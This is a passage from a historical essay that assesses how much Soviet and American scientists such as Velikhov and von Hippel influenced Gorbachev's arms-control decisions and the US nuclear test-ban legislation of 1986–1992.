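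The third meeting was with the board of the International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity, which Velikhov had set up to pay for work on disarmament and other global problems. It almost certainly took place on 15 January 1988, although von Hippel and Kurokawa place it immediately after the February 1987 forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev and the International Foundation* (1988), published two months after the meeting, gives the January date. An earlier article by von Hippel, *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (2017), also dates it to January 1988. Newspapers reported it at the time, including the Los Angeles Times in *Sakharov Meets Gorbachev on Rights Issue* (1988). The organisers had announced the foundation at the forum, which may explain the mistake.

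The eleven-month difference in dates matters to any claim of influence. At the board meeting, Jeremy Stone of the FAS advised Gorbachev to treat SDI as a political problem that he could finesse. In February 1987 Gorbachev was about to decide whether to separate a missile treaty from the dispute over SDI, but by January 1988, when the board met, he had already signed the treaty. A historian who dated the meeting to February 1987 might credit Stone's remarks with a decision that Gorbachev had made almost a year before he heard them.

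The meeting lasted three hours and involved about two dozen directors and advisers. Gorbachev spoke, listened and spoke again, so each guest had only a few minutes, but he did give some substantive answers. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former adviser, urged Gorbachev to halve the Soviet nuclear arsenal without waiting for the Americans. Gorbachev said he agreed morally but that "unilateral reductions produce little in the way of results."

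Sakharov gave him a list of political prisoners, which had 200 names according to the Associated Press' *Sakharov Meets Gorbachev* (1988), issued the same day. The Los Angeles Times reported that Gorbachev did not comment on the list. Von Hippel remembers him answering that they couldn't go too fast, mentioning China's Red Guards, and then having an aide take the list. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, which doesn't mention the list, Gorbachev said that Sakharov wanted to jump over stages and that the Soviet Union did not want a Chinese-style cultural revolution. Von Hippel therefore seems to have remembered the comparison with China correctly, though Gorbachev may have been talking about reform in general rather than the list.

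### The conversation the KGB passed on

Sakharov's words had reached Gorbachev through a KGB transcript eleven months before the two men met. On 11 February 1987, three days before Sakharov's speech, Stone and von Hippel visited him in his Moscow apartment. The doorbell rang every ten minutes or so, and Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, told them to ignore it because it was "just the KGB." The conversation was bugged, and the KGB's head, Viktor Chebrikov, sent Gorbachev a partial transcript.

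The transcript became public in 1992, when the new Russian government released a collection of Communist Party documents. Matthew Evangelista obtained a copy and gave it to von Hippel. Someone had underlined von Hippel's statements that Soviet warheads had higher explosive yields than American ones, and that the Soviet Union was about five years behind in making warheads lighter for a given yield. The same person or another reader had marked Sakharov's remark that missiles in silos carried a much larger share of Soviet strategic warheads than of American ones.

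Von Hippel thinks Gorbachev may have been looking for facts to use in arguments with his colleagues. The halt to Soviet nuclear testing was about to end, and a comparison of warheads may have been relevant to that debate. But von Hippel allows that the KGB may have done the underlining, in which case it reflects only what the KGB thought Gorbachev should notice.

Even if Gorbachev made the marks, they don't show that the conversation changed his mind about SDI. Stone had argued that the Soviet Union should ignore SDI and pursue nuclear cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. The passages that von Hippel describes as underlined are mostly facts about the balance of forces. The KGB had also chosen which parts of the conversation to send, although the speakers had not asked it to carry a message.

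One other marked passage concerned travel rather than weapons. Stone had passed on Senator Edward Kennedy's invitation to visit the United States, and Sakharov replied that the authorities would not let him go without "very strong pressure" from abroad. The following year the foundation's leaders, including Velikhov, raised Sakharov's case.

Some foreign visitors already assumed that their hosts were recording them. Garwin recalls that at earlier meetings in Moscow, all the Soviet participants sometimes left the Americans talking among themselves. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed.

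### Five advisers compared

The people Americans thought of as Gorbachev's scientists had very different kinds of access to him. In the table, an asterisk marks a contact known only from the adviser's own recollection.

| Adviser | Office | Direct contact with Gorbachev | Contact through others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evgeny Velikhov | Vice president of the Academy of Sciences; founder of the Committee of Soviet Scientists | Trip to Britain, 1984; meetings with foreign scientists, 1986–88; private talks about seismic monitoring\* and Sakharov's travel\* | Akhromeyev\*; Dobrynin\* |
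| Roald Sagdeev | Director of the Space Research Institute; Velikhov's deputy and later successor on the committee | Spoke at the foundation meeting, January 1988; request for help on limiting missiles at sea\* | Velikhov; the committee's studies of SDI |
| Georgii Arbatov | Director of the Institute for US and Canadian Studies | Velikhov called him "very close to Gorbachev" but described no meeting | His institute, founded in 1967 to advise the leadership on the United States |
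| Andrei Kokoshin | Arbatov's deputy at the institute; a deputy chairman of Velikhov's committee | Travelled with Gorbachev to the Malta summit, 1989 | Velikhov; von Hippel's Kremlin speech; Foreign Ministry discussions |
| Andrei Sakharov | No government post; elected to the new parliament in 1989 | Telephone call, December 1986; foundation meeting, January 1988 | The KGB transcript; von Hippel's Kremlin speech; Velikhov |

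Velikhov has the longest list of contacts, but the better-documented ones are mostly trips and large meetings. The private talks, where he may have had the most influence, have weaker records and are marked with asterisks.

In *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Lambeth (1990) places Kokoshin at Malta. Lambeth was sceptical about how much access civilian experts had, and found that their ties to policymakers were "largely personal rather than institutional." He thought Aleksandr Yakovlev, Gorbachev's closest ally on the Politburo, probably protected them from day to day. The Foreign Ministry invited Kokoshin and Alexei Arbatov, Georgii's son, to informal discussions with officials, including General Staff officers. But Lambeth saw no sign that the ministry gave them classified data or a part in its planning.

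Some of the experts said much the same. Aleksandr Savelyev of IMEMO complained that the military asked his institute for reports but gave little feedback: "The marshals regard us as incompetent." Even the Foreign Ministry had trouble getting information. Von Hippel used to bring its officials copies of the Pentagon's annual book on Soviet forces, and one exclaimed that the Soviet defence ministry didn't let them have this kind of material.

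Lambeth wrote mainly about researchers at social science institutes, and his findings fit Kokoshin and the Arbatovs better than Velikhov. Velikhov had worked on military lasers and led a secret study for the defence minister, so officers could not dismiss him as an amateur. He could take a technical argument to the military as well as to Gorbachev. Kokoshin understood military policy but depended more on others to get him a hearing.

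### How the access ended

In the spring of 1989 Gorbachev asked Velikhov to chair the defence committee of the new Soviet parliament. Velikhov consulted Sagdeev, who remembers them agreeing that the job would mean giving up science. Velikhov accepted anyway because he wanted to reform the armed forces, but then heard nothing more. In the second week of the session he asked Sagdeev to find out what had happened. Yevgeny Primakov, an old friend of Sagdeev's, told Sagdeev that the military-industrial complex wanted its own man in the post.

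Velikhov had given its leaders many reasons to oppose him. He had brought foreigners to secret sites, and the military had called the seismic stations in Kazakhstan treason. He told Spencer that Gorbachev put Oleg Baklanov, a Central Committee secretary, in control of the committee, and that his own years in the parliament were "not very fruitful."

Velikhov lost Gorbachev's support gradually. In July 1989, after the committee post had gone to someone else, Gorbachev still backed his plan to let American scientists test radiation detectors on a Soviet missile cruiser. Velikhov says he lost contact with Gorbachev in the last two years of Gorbachev's presidency, when Gorbachev "turned to the right." The two also disagreed about private property, on which Velikhov found him "very difficult to educate."

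Velikhov also mentions that Gorbachev chose Guri Marchuk, with whom Velikhov did not get on, to lead the Academy of Sciences. But Marchuk already held that post when the foundation's board met in January 1988, so his appointment can't by itself explain a break that came later. The political shift is a better explanation. Von Hippel likewise remembers hardliners forcing Gorbachev to side with them from about 1989. When von Hippel raised this with Velikhov, he replied, "You shouldn't fall dead before you're shot."

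Other channels closed around the same time. Wiesner, von Hippel and the other American board members left the foundation a couple of years after it started, because Velikhov would not dismiss a Russian deputy director they believed was corrupt. Akhromeyev, who had supported Gorbachev's early arms-control policies, sided with the coup against him in August 1991 and killed himself when it failed.

Lambeth had expected civilian influence to depend on Gorbachev's personal fortunes. Velikhov thought this was true of some people who had been very close to Gorbachev, such as Georgii Arbatov, but denied that it was true of himself. He had stayed on friendly terms with Boris Yeltsin, whose country house was near his own, and they sometimes drank together. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, he telephoned Yeltsin to argue for saving the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He also took three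 decrees to the airport, including one to protect the Kurchatov Institute, which he now directed, and Yeltsin signed them before flying to Germany. Kokoshin did well too, becoming a deputy defence minister.

Velikhov is again the source for these years, and as director of a large institute, he had reason to present himself as still well connected. He says that Yeltsin put him on Russia's Defence Council in 1996, and that he helped persuade Yeltsin to create a ministry of atomic energy and a space agency. Velikhov also joined Yeltsin at Camp David for talks with President Bush about a joint defence against missiles, but nothing came of them. By 1997 the people around Yeltsin had made the president harder to reach, though Velikhov said he still managed it sometimes.

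## What access to Gorbachev changed and what it did not

Velikhov's access to Gorbachev helped him most when he wanted permission to bring foreigners to a secret site, and much less when he wanted the leadership to give up a weapons programme. Four decisions between 1985 and 1988 show the difference. Other people were also trying to influence Gorbachev on each one.

### American seismologists near the test site

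After Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, American officials suggested that the Soviets were cheating with small explosions. In October Velikhov proposed to von Hippel that a credible third party might come and check. Von Hippel and Kurokawa write that von Hippel found three candidates. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, could not monitor the halt unless the United States joined it. The US Geological Survey dropped out because the Reagan administration would not let it take part. That left the NRDC, whose physicist Thomas Cochran brought a plan for monitoring stations around both countries' test sites to a Moscow workshop in May 1986. According to von Hippel and his coauthors, Velikhov spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed an agreement.

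Dobrynin and the Central Committee's head of defence industry asked why Americans should come to Kazakhstan when Soviet scientists could not go to Nevada. The defence ministry complained that 300 kilometres from the test site was too close. Velikhov told Spencer that he answered the demand for symmetry by arguing that the project worked against the Americans, so Moscow needed nothing in return.

By the time the Politburo discussed the project, the seismologists were already in Kazakhstan. There are two accounts of what Gorbachev then told Velikhov. In the one von Hippel heard, Gorbachev suggested stopping. That account calls for more caution because it makes a better story. In either case, Velikhov only needed Gorbachev to let the Americans stay. If Velikhov had waited for the Politburo before inviting them, he would have needed Gorbachev to overrule the objectors.

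Velikhov also had the Central Committee's formal permission for the experiment. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, published this permission and the Committee's order that the propaganda department exploit the experiment, from the files of Vitaly Katayev, who worked on the Committee's defence staff. The agreement with the NRDC also made a concession to the military by requiring the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed.

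Of the four decisions, this one shows an adviser's influence most clearly. Velikhov suggested outside monitoring, found a partner through von Hippel and kept going when senior officials objected. But Gorbachev had stopped testing before Velikhov made his proposal, and the monitoring stations could not preserve the halt. They won support in the US Congress for a test ban, but Reagan did not join the halt, and Gorbachev let Soviet testing resume in February 1987.

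### A sceptical report and a Soviet SDI

Soon after Reagan announced SDI, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, asked a group under Velikhov to assess lasers and other beam weapons. Drawing on Soviet documents, Podvig reports in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the group's main conclusion was that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. But in an essay for Boston Review, the historian Vladislav Zubok infers from the recollections of two Soviet officials that Velikhov's commission "waffled".

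Both descriptions could be right. A finding that beam weapons were at least 15 years away would reassure someone worried about an American attack in the 1980s, but a weapons designer could read it as a reason to start work now. Podvig notes that internal reports called for more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the defence industry make its case.

The industry got its way at first. In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large research programmes. One dealt mainly with ground-based missile defences, and the other with space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a multi-layered defence. The leaders did not commit to deploying anything, and many of the projects dated from the 1970s. Still, they had approved something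 like a Soviet SDI while one of SDI's best-known Soviet critics was advising the General Secretary.

This supports Velikhov's admission that he failed to win over the officials who feared SDI. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, Velikhov (1989) wrote in an American physics magazine that scientists had persuaded Soviet leaders to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s, but the July 1985 decision contradicts this for the mid-1980s. The decision also contradicts his claim in the Spencer interview that the Soviet Union spent no money on Star Wars.

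The scientists had recommended cheap countermeasures instead, and these did become policy in 1987. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on defeating an American missile defence, and they presented their programmes in July 1987. Engineers would shorten the time a missile's engines burned, so that an interceptor had less time to hit it, and rotate the missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. Other projects covered decoys and attacks on the satellites that an American system would need.

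Velikhov believed that Gorbachev grasped the idea after the scientists explained it. But the idea had other sponsors. Zubok writes that Andropov and Ustinov authorised research on countermeasures in 1983, and that designers and scientists drew up 200 options and cut them to 30. They put the cost at a tenth of the American programme's. The academic scientists were therefore promoting a policy that offered part of the weapons industry plenty of work.

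Negotiations with Washington did more than scientific criticism to weaken the Soviet version of SDI. One of its leading projects was Skif, a spacecraft that would eventually carry a laser for attacking satellites. In February 1987 officials cancelled the weapons-related experiments planned for its first test flight. Podvig thinks this was probably because at Reykjavik the Soviet side had demanded limits on testing defences in space, and could hardly be seen doing such tests itself. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment, in May, and a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

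### Untying missile cuts from SDI

At Reykjavik the Soviet delegation offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles, but only as part of a package that also limited SDI. Reagan refused the limits and the summit failed. Someone then had to persuade Gorbachev to accept a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the weapons that threatened Europe, while SDI went ahead.

When Spencer asked, Velikhov said he had not urged Gorbachev to ignore SDI. He did recall discussing the package with Gorbachev, who at first favoured keeping the European missiles separate. Velikhov estimated that the decision to link them wasted half a year.

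In early 1987, several people urged Gorbachev's government to untie the package. Sakharov did so at the February forum. According to a National Security Archive summary (2019), American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, told Akhromeyev that no further progress was possible with a package and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately. On 25 February, Aleksandr Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a memorandum recommending the same. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

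Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, conclude that Yakovlev's memorandum persuaded Gorbachev. It argued mainly that, because the Republican right was strong and a presidential election was approaching, Gorbachev had to sign a smaller treaty soon if he wanted a major one on strategic weapons while Reagan was still in office. The journalist Frances FitzGerald credits Sakharov's speech instead, but Savranskaya and Blanton think Gorbachev's internal documents point to other people.

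Gorbachev also talked about the decision in political terms. The National Security Archive has published notes of a leadership discussion in which Dobrynin says the main aspect of the question is political. Gorbachev says that untying the package and cutting 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles would make the biggest impression on world opinion. Neither man mentions in the notes whether SDI could work.

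The scientists had still helped make the decision possible. Savranskaya and Blanton partly credit Velikhov and Sagdeev for the fading fear of SDI, though they think the trust that grew out of two summits with Reagan may have mattered more. The fear had begun to fade by March 1986, when Gorbachev told the Politburo, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!", but he then spent almost a year insisting on limits to SDI.

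The evidence for Yakovlev's influence is strong by the standards of this subject, because his memorandum survives and the decision followed within a day. But the speed also leaves some doubt, since Gorbachev might have already made up his mind and wanted a close ally to put the case on paper before a Politburo meeting. The countermeasure programmes can't explain the February decision, because the leadership did not see them until July. They may have made it easier to stop treating SDI as an obstacle later that year, when Gorbachev signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

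### The letter about tanks

Earlier events make the October 1987 letter from von Hippel and three West European analysts look much less influential than the letter, Gorbachev's friendly reply and his December 1988 announcement alone would suggest.

In June 1986 the Soviet government proposed that both sides cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. Margaret Thatcher visited Moscow in March 1987 and told Gorbachev that the position of Soviet forces, and memories of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, frightened Europeans. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, he repeatedly mentioned her explanation in Politburo discussions of military doctrine. By May Gorbachev admitted that the Soviet side had superior conventional forces in Europe, including 27,000 tanks, and hinted that he might cut some of them unilaterally. The four analysts drafted their letter only in September, at a Pugwash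 meeting in Austria.

The letter also proposed that both alliances reduce to equal levels, which would have required an agreement, whereas in December 1988 Gorbachev promised to withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for one. A closer precedent for his promise came from a workshop in Moscow in May 1987, where von Hippel and other members of an American group suggested that the Soviet Union withdraw 1,000 tanks unilaterally to get the stalled talks moving. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces resembled the letter more closely, but many governments had helped to shape it.

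Soviet advisers may even have prompted the letter. Von Hippel and Kurokawa discuss whether the idea came from Kokoshin, who had already helped with von Hippel's Kremlin speech. Von Hippel doesn't remember who suggested writing to Gorbachev, but thinks Kokoshin "may have planted the seed." If so, Gorbachev received a Soviet analyst's preferred policy in a letter signed by four foreigners. Von Hippel also assumed at the time that somebody had written Gorbachev's reply for him.

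The military resisted more here than over SDI. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Akhromeyev to introduce a new doctrine that would justify deep cuts in Soviet forces in Europe. When Akhromeyev presented a draft at the General Staff's academy, Zubok writes, officers reacted with shock and muffled "cries of treason." The Defence Council approved it anyway. In May 1987 a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, lost his job, and by the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced the ministry's whole top level and every commander of a military district. When he announced the tank withdrawals, many of the men best placed to obstruct them had gone.

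The letter may still have had some effect, perhaps by encouraging Gorbachev or giving Kokoshin something to quote. But in January 1988, three months after the letter, Gorbachev was still telling Jerome Wiesner that unilateral nuclear cuts achieved little. His reasons for favoring unilateral cuts, at least in tanks, probably became stronger later that year.

### Opening the Krasnoyarsk radar

The location of the radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was a diplomatic problem. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and Krasnoyarsk is deep inside Russia. American officials called the radar a violation. A more serious question was whether it could direct interceptors in a battle.

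Velikhov first tried to open a different site. On 7 February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon claimed the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. Akhromeyev took an interest, as did the head of the KGB and the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would see how old the equipment was, and on 12 February the committee turned him down. According to Hoffman, the Soviets had nothing to hide at Sary Shagan except how far their technology had fallen behind.

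In September Velikhov got permission from Gorbachev to take members of Congress, Cochran and some journalists to the radar at Krasnoyarsk. They took over 1,000 photographs, and nobody tried to stop them. Von Hippel and colleagues explain that the visitors could tell from the structure that it was an early-warning radar, though one in the wrong place. The builders had not hardened it against nearby nuclear explosions, and the spacing of the receivers implied a wavelength too long for directing a battle.

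Velikhov wanted the Soviet government to use these findings. It could have admitted that the radar was for early warning and argued that the treaty's purpose was intact, because the radar could not guide interceptors. He complained to Spencer that Shevardnadze never used the visitors' report and that officials made the "stupid decision" to say the radar tracked satellites. The Soviet Union eventually had to demolish the radar.

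The report might not have saved the radar anyway. In October 1987 Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a one-year pause in construction, and Shultz replied that only dismantling it would be enough. The radar was not at the edge of the country, and nothing the visitors had found could change that. In November five senior officials, including Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum suggesting that Moscow act on the radar only in return for American concessions.

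Shevardnadze admitted the violation in 1989, telling the Soviet parliament that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this explanation because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum, but he still counts the admission as a result of Velikhov's campaign for openness. The visit may have made the old story harder to maintain, but Soviet officials learned nothing new from it. Katayev had acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in December 1986, nine months before the Americans arrived.

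Velikhov's access to Gorbachev thus got the Americans in but gave him no control over what the Foreign Ministry did next. He eventually got his way over Sary Shagan and took an American group there in July 1989. Velikhov told Cochran that Gorbachev personally had to approve the American visits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*.

### The risk of one trusted scientist

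Personal access to Gorbachev carried risks. Gorbachev told the world that instruments could detect a ship's warheads from miles away, a claim that came from Velikhov and had not been checked. Velikhov told Spencer only that "some people here" had made mistakes.

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested their radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea that was carrying one nuclear-armed missile. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from up to 70 metres away. The American gamma-ray detector had to be placed on top of the launch tube for tens of minutes.

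The mistake did limited damage. Even after the test, American negotiators refused to include nuclear cruise missiles on ships in the strategic weapons treaty, and the two sides settled for a limit of 880 missiles each and an annual exchange of numbers. The mistake could have been much more serious if a treaty had relied on the supposed method.

Gorbachev overruled an objection to the experiment from Yulii Khariton, who had directed the first Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory for more than 40 years. Khariton argued that if the Americans recorded the warhead's gamma rays, they might work out its design. Von Hippel and Kurokawa record that he was right. Designers at an American weapons laboratory calculated the radiation from every design they could think of and found one that matched the measurements fairly well. Von Hippel doubts that this harmed Soviet security.

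Gorbachev was poorly equipped to judge between his experts. He had spent most of his career on agriculture and Party work, and Zubok cites a minister who remembered him asking in 1987 whether missiles could really be turned back after launch. An adviser whom such a leader trusts can get both good and bad proposals past officials who would block them, and the leader may not be able to tell which are good.

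### Did they change his mind?

The advisers' accounts make more sense if Gorbachev learned from them, but there is also much evidence that he chose people who already agreed with him. He promoted Yakovlev, Shevardnadze and Anatoly Chernyaev, who became his foreign-policy assistant, and used his office to advance their ideas. He and Shevardnadze gradually shut out Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister who insisted on strict equality in arms cuts. Gorbachev also controlled who attended meetings. In April 1987 he agreed with Shultz to give up the Oka, a new missile whose tested range was too short to fall under the planned treaty. Akhromeyev strongly opposed this concession, and Savranskaya and Blanton found from the transcripts that he joined the meeting only after Gorbachev had made it.

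Gorbachev also took ideas from people who disagreed with him, so selection doesn't explain everything. His January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 came from Akhromeyev and a small group on the General Staff. They had begun preparing it in secret in 1985 and waited until he was likely to accept it. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, the drafters thought Washington would almost certainly refuse, and wanted a stronger negotiating position and good propaganda. Gorbachev had just met Reagan in Geneva and thought Reagan might agree. Grachev argues that Gorbachev trapped the military into supporting very deep cuts by adopting its own plan.

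The boldest disarmament proposal of Gorbachev's early years did not come from the scientists or his reformist allies. Chernyaev admired the announcement at the time but later dismissed the plan as mainly military propaganda. Gorbachev seems to have chosen proposals much as he chose people, by whether they served an aim he already had.

The missile package is the closest case to an adviser changing Gorbachev's mind. Gorbachev had persuaded the rest of the leadership to accept it before Reykjavik, but four months later Yakovlev told him to abandon it, and he did. If Velikhov is right that Gorbachev had originally preferred to keep the issues separate, Yakovlev brought him back to an earlier opinion. That would still count as influence, because Gorbachev might have decided later without the advice, and there was limited time to reach an agreement with Reagan.

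Yakovlev was also one of the people Gorbachev had promoted for sharing his outlook, so both explanations apply. Gorbachev selected people who wanted to end the arms race, then let some of them change his mind about how to do it. The scientists mostly influenced his choice of methods. Nobody has produced a case in which Velikhov convinced Gorbachev to want disarmament, but Velikhov did convince him to let Americans monitor the test site, or at least left him no easy way to refuse.

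### Money and conviction

A simpler explanation for the whole retreat is that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race, so Gorbachev had to look for a way out whoever was advising him. He himself told his colleagues before Reykjavik that if a new round of the arms race began, "we will lose it, because we are at the limit of our capabilities." The reformers around him also believed that Brezhnev's pursuit of equality with the United States had starved the civilian economy.

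But the economy did not determine which cuts Gorbachev made, or when. In July 1985, with the economy already in trouble, the leadership approved the expensive response to SDI. Within two years it had a far cheaper one, so the cost of matching SDI cannot have forced him to give up his missiles. Even after Reykjavik he told the Politburo that "we should not touch our allocations for defense." He may have said this to calm the generals, but it suggests that saving money was not his main purpose.

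Economic pressure best explains the conventional cuts of December 1988. Zubok finds that the budget was under serious strain by the end of that year, partly because of the Stalinist economic system and partly because of Gorbachev's own errors. That strain could also explain why Gorbachev was readier to act alone in December than he had been in January.

Zubok nevertheless thinks that Gorbachev's plans for reform, and his almost messianic belief in a new kind of world politics, mattered far more than the budget. His behaviour in one exercise fits this view. When officers simulated a nuclear attack and asked him to order retaliation, by his own account he answered, "I will not press the button even for training purposes." He told several of these stories in the 1990s, when he had a reputation as a peacemaker to protect. But notes of Politburo meetings from 1986 also show him arguing for the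 abolition of nuclear weapons, so he did not invent the conviction afterwards.

Conviction explains the general direction of Gorbachev's policy better than money does, which leaves less for his advisers to have changed. But scientists could still have shaped his beliefs about nuclear war. When he described taking charge of the nuclear arsenal in 1985, he mentioned that he already knew the report on "nuclear winter", the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet. That idea had reached him from scientists before he was in a position to have science advisers of his own.

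The participants' accounts are most useful for explaining what the larger explanations leave out. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran say only that they helped, along with many others, and as participants they have some interest in saying so. But neither a failing economy nor a hatred of nuclear weapons required Gorbachev to let an American environmental group set up seismometers in Kazakhstan. Velikhov had to think of the idea and then keep the Americans there when the Politburo hesitated.

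## How American scientists worked without Reagan's support

Von Hippel spoke to Gorbachev three times but had no comparable way to reach President Reagan, who opposed a test ban. When he came home from explaining seismology to Gorbachev in July 1986, a reporter for his local newspaper, the *Trenton Times*, asked whether he would meet Reagan too. He said "Of course!" and the headline read "von Hippel willing to meet with Reagan." Von Hippel and Kurokawa tell the story as a joke.

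American scientists had once advised the president regularly through the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower created in 1957 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were mostly university and industry scientists who served part-time and could disagree with the president without risking their careers. They saw secret information and could tell him that a weapon his own officials wanted would not work. Jerome Wiesner chaired the committee under Kennedy, and Richard Garwin was a member. President Nixon abolished it in 1973, after Garwin and others had publicly opposed projects he favoured, including a supersonic airliner. Congress restored the White House science office in 1976. Reagan chose the physicist George Keyworth as his science adviser, but had no similar committee reporting directly to him.

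### A month from the first data to a House vote

Scientists who wanted a test ban therefore turned to Congress. Christopher Paine, who worked for Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, went to the May 1986 workshop in Moscow that led to the monitoring stations. The first station in Kazakhstan began operating on 9 July, and its early seismograms showed earthquakes but no nuclear tests. The seismologists gave copies to test-ban supporters in Congress, and Markey held one up in the House chamber.

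Markey and Paine worked on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The NRDC briefed members of Congress and their staffs. The House passed the measure on 8 August; Risse-Kappen mistakenly dates the vote to the autumn. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the measure as a one-year cut-off of funds for all but the smallest tests, and as the first binding halt to testing that the House had adopted.

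Thirty days of recordings could not have shown whether a test ban was verifiable. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *It's Encouraging*, pointed out that quite different geology under the American and Soviet test sites made explosions hard to compare. The NRDC's explanation for the vote is more plausible. It reported that moderates such as Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to inspection had changed. The NRDC had an interest in claiming credit, but a seismogram from Kazakhstan did prove that the Soviet Union had let Americans in.

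The victory lasted about two months. House and Senate negotiators dropped the cut-off just days before the Reykjavik summit in October.

### Six more years to a law

The administration's main public argument was that the Soviet Union could cheat. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) accuse officials of exaggerating how hard cheating would be to detect so that they could continue testing. Paine was not neutral, since he had worked on the 1986 measure and then joined the NRDC, but much of the paper's argument is arithmetic that readers can check.

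Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of its seismic waves. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb looks bigger when it explodes in Kazakhstan. When seismologists applied a formula based on Nevada to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed to correct for the difference but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty.

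Officials also told Congress that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. This was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. Combining methods reduces the uncertainty. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to a factor of K, together they are accurate to a factor of $K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$. For example, three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union made the extra methods more practical.

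Reagan's officials preferred a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. They have to know in advance where the other side will test, so CORRTEX can't detect a secret explosion. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked CORRTEX for this reason, since time spent discussing it would help them "stave off demands" for a complete ban. It also wasn't obviously more accurate than seismology. At a joint experiment in Nevada that year, CORRTEX reportedly put an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140.

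In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Officials meanwhile complained that seismologists had no hard data from there, although the private project was collecting some. Its scientists set off chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled by a large cavern, a scenario often raised by people who expected cheating. Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, wrote that stations well over 1,000 kilometres away could easily detect the signals, according to Physics Today (1987).

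The politics changed more than the science before 1992. The Soviet Union collapsed, Russia continued the testing halt Gorbachev had announced in October 1991, and France joined it in April 1992. In June the House voted 237–167 for a one-year American halt, according to LCV's *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. President Bush tried to prevent a stricter law by limiting American tests to six a year.

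On 3 August Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed an amendment in the Senate with the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Bennett Johnston, who was helping to manage the bill, replied that most American warheads lacked modern safety features, such as explosives that are nearly impossible to set off by accident, and that adding them required tests. He also submitted descriptions of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons. The amendment already allowed some tests for adding safety features, and it passed 68 to 26. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

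The White House had threatened a veto. But Congress had attached the amendment to a spending bill that also paid for the Supercollider, an $8 billion physics project in Bush's home state of Texas, and it was an election year. The Independent reported that he signed "against his better judgement". The law had four main terms:

- The United States could not test before 1 July 1993.
- After that it could carry out up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996. At most three could check reliability and three could be joint tests with Britain. The rest had to improve safety.
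- The president had to report to Congress on plans to resume negotiations for a complete ban.
- After 30 September 1996 the United States could not test at all, unless another country did so after that date.

The exception for foreign tests was missing from the version that Hatfield introduced in August.

President Clinton never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt by 15 months, as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests* reported.

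The seismograms of 1986 probably helped the 1992 law pass, but only to a limited extent, by weakening the argument that nobody could verify a ban. In 1992 Johnston was arguing about accidents, and the amendment's sponsors could answer him by allowing a fixed number of tests. But the law passed after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and the end of the Cold War had also made Soviet cheating less frightening. Nobody can cleanly separate that effect from the effect of the seismograms.

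### Congress and anti-satellite weapons

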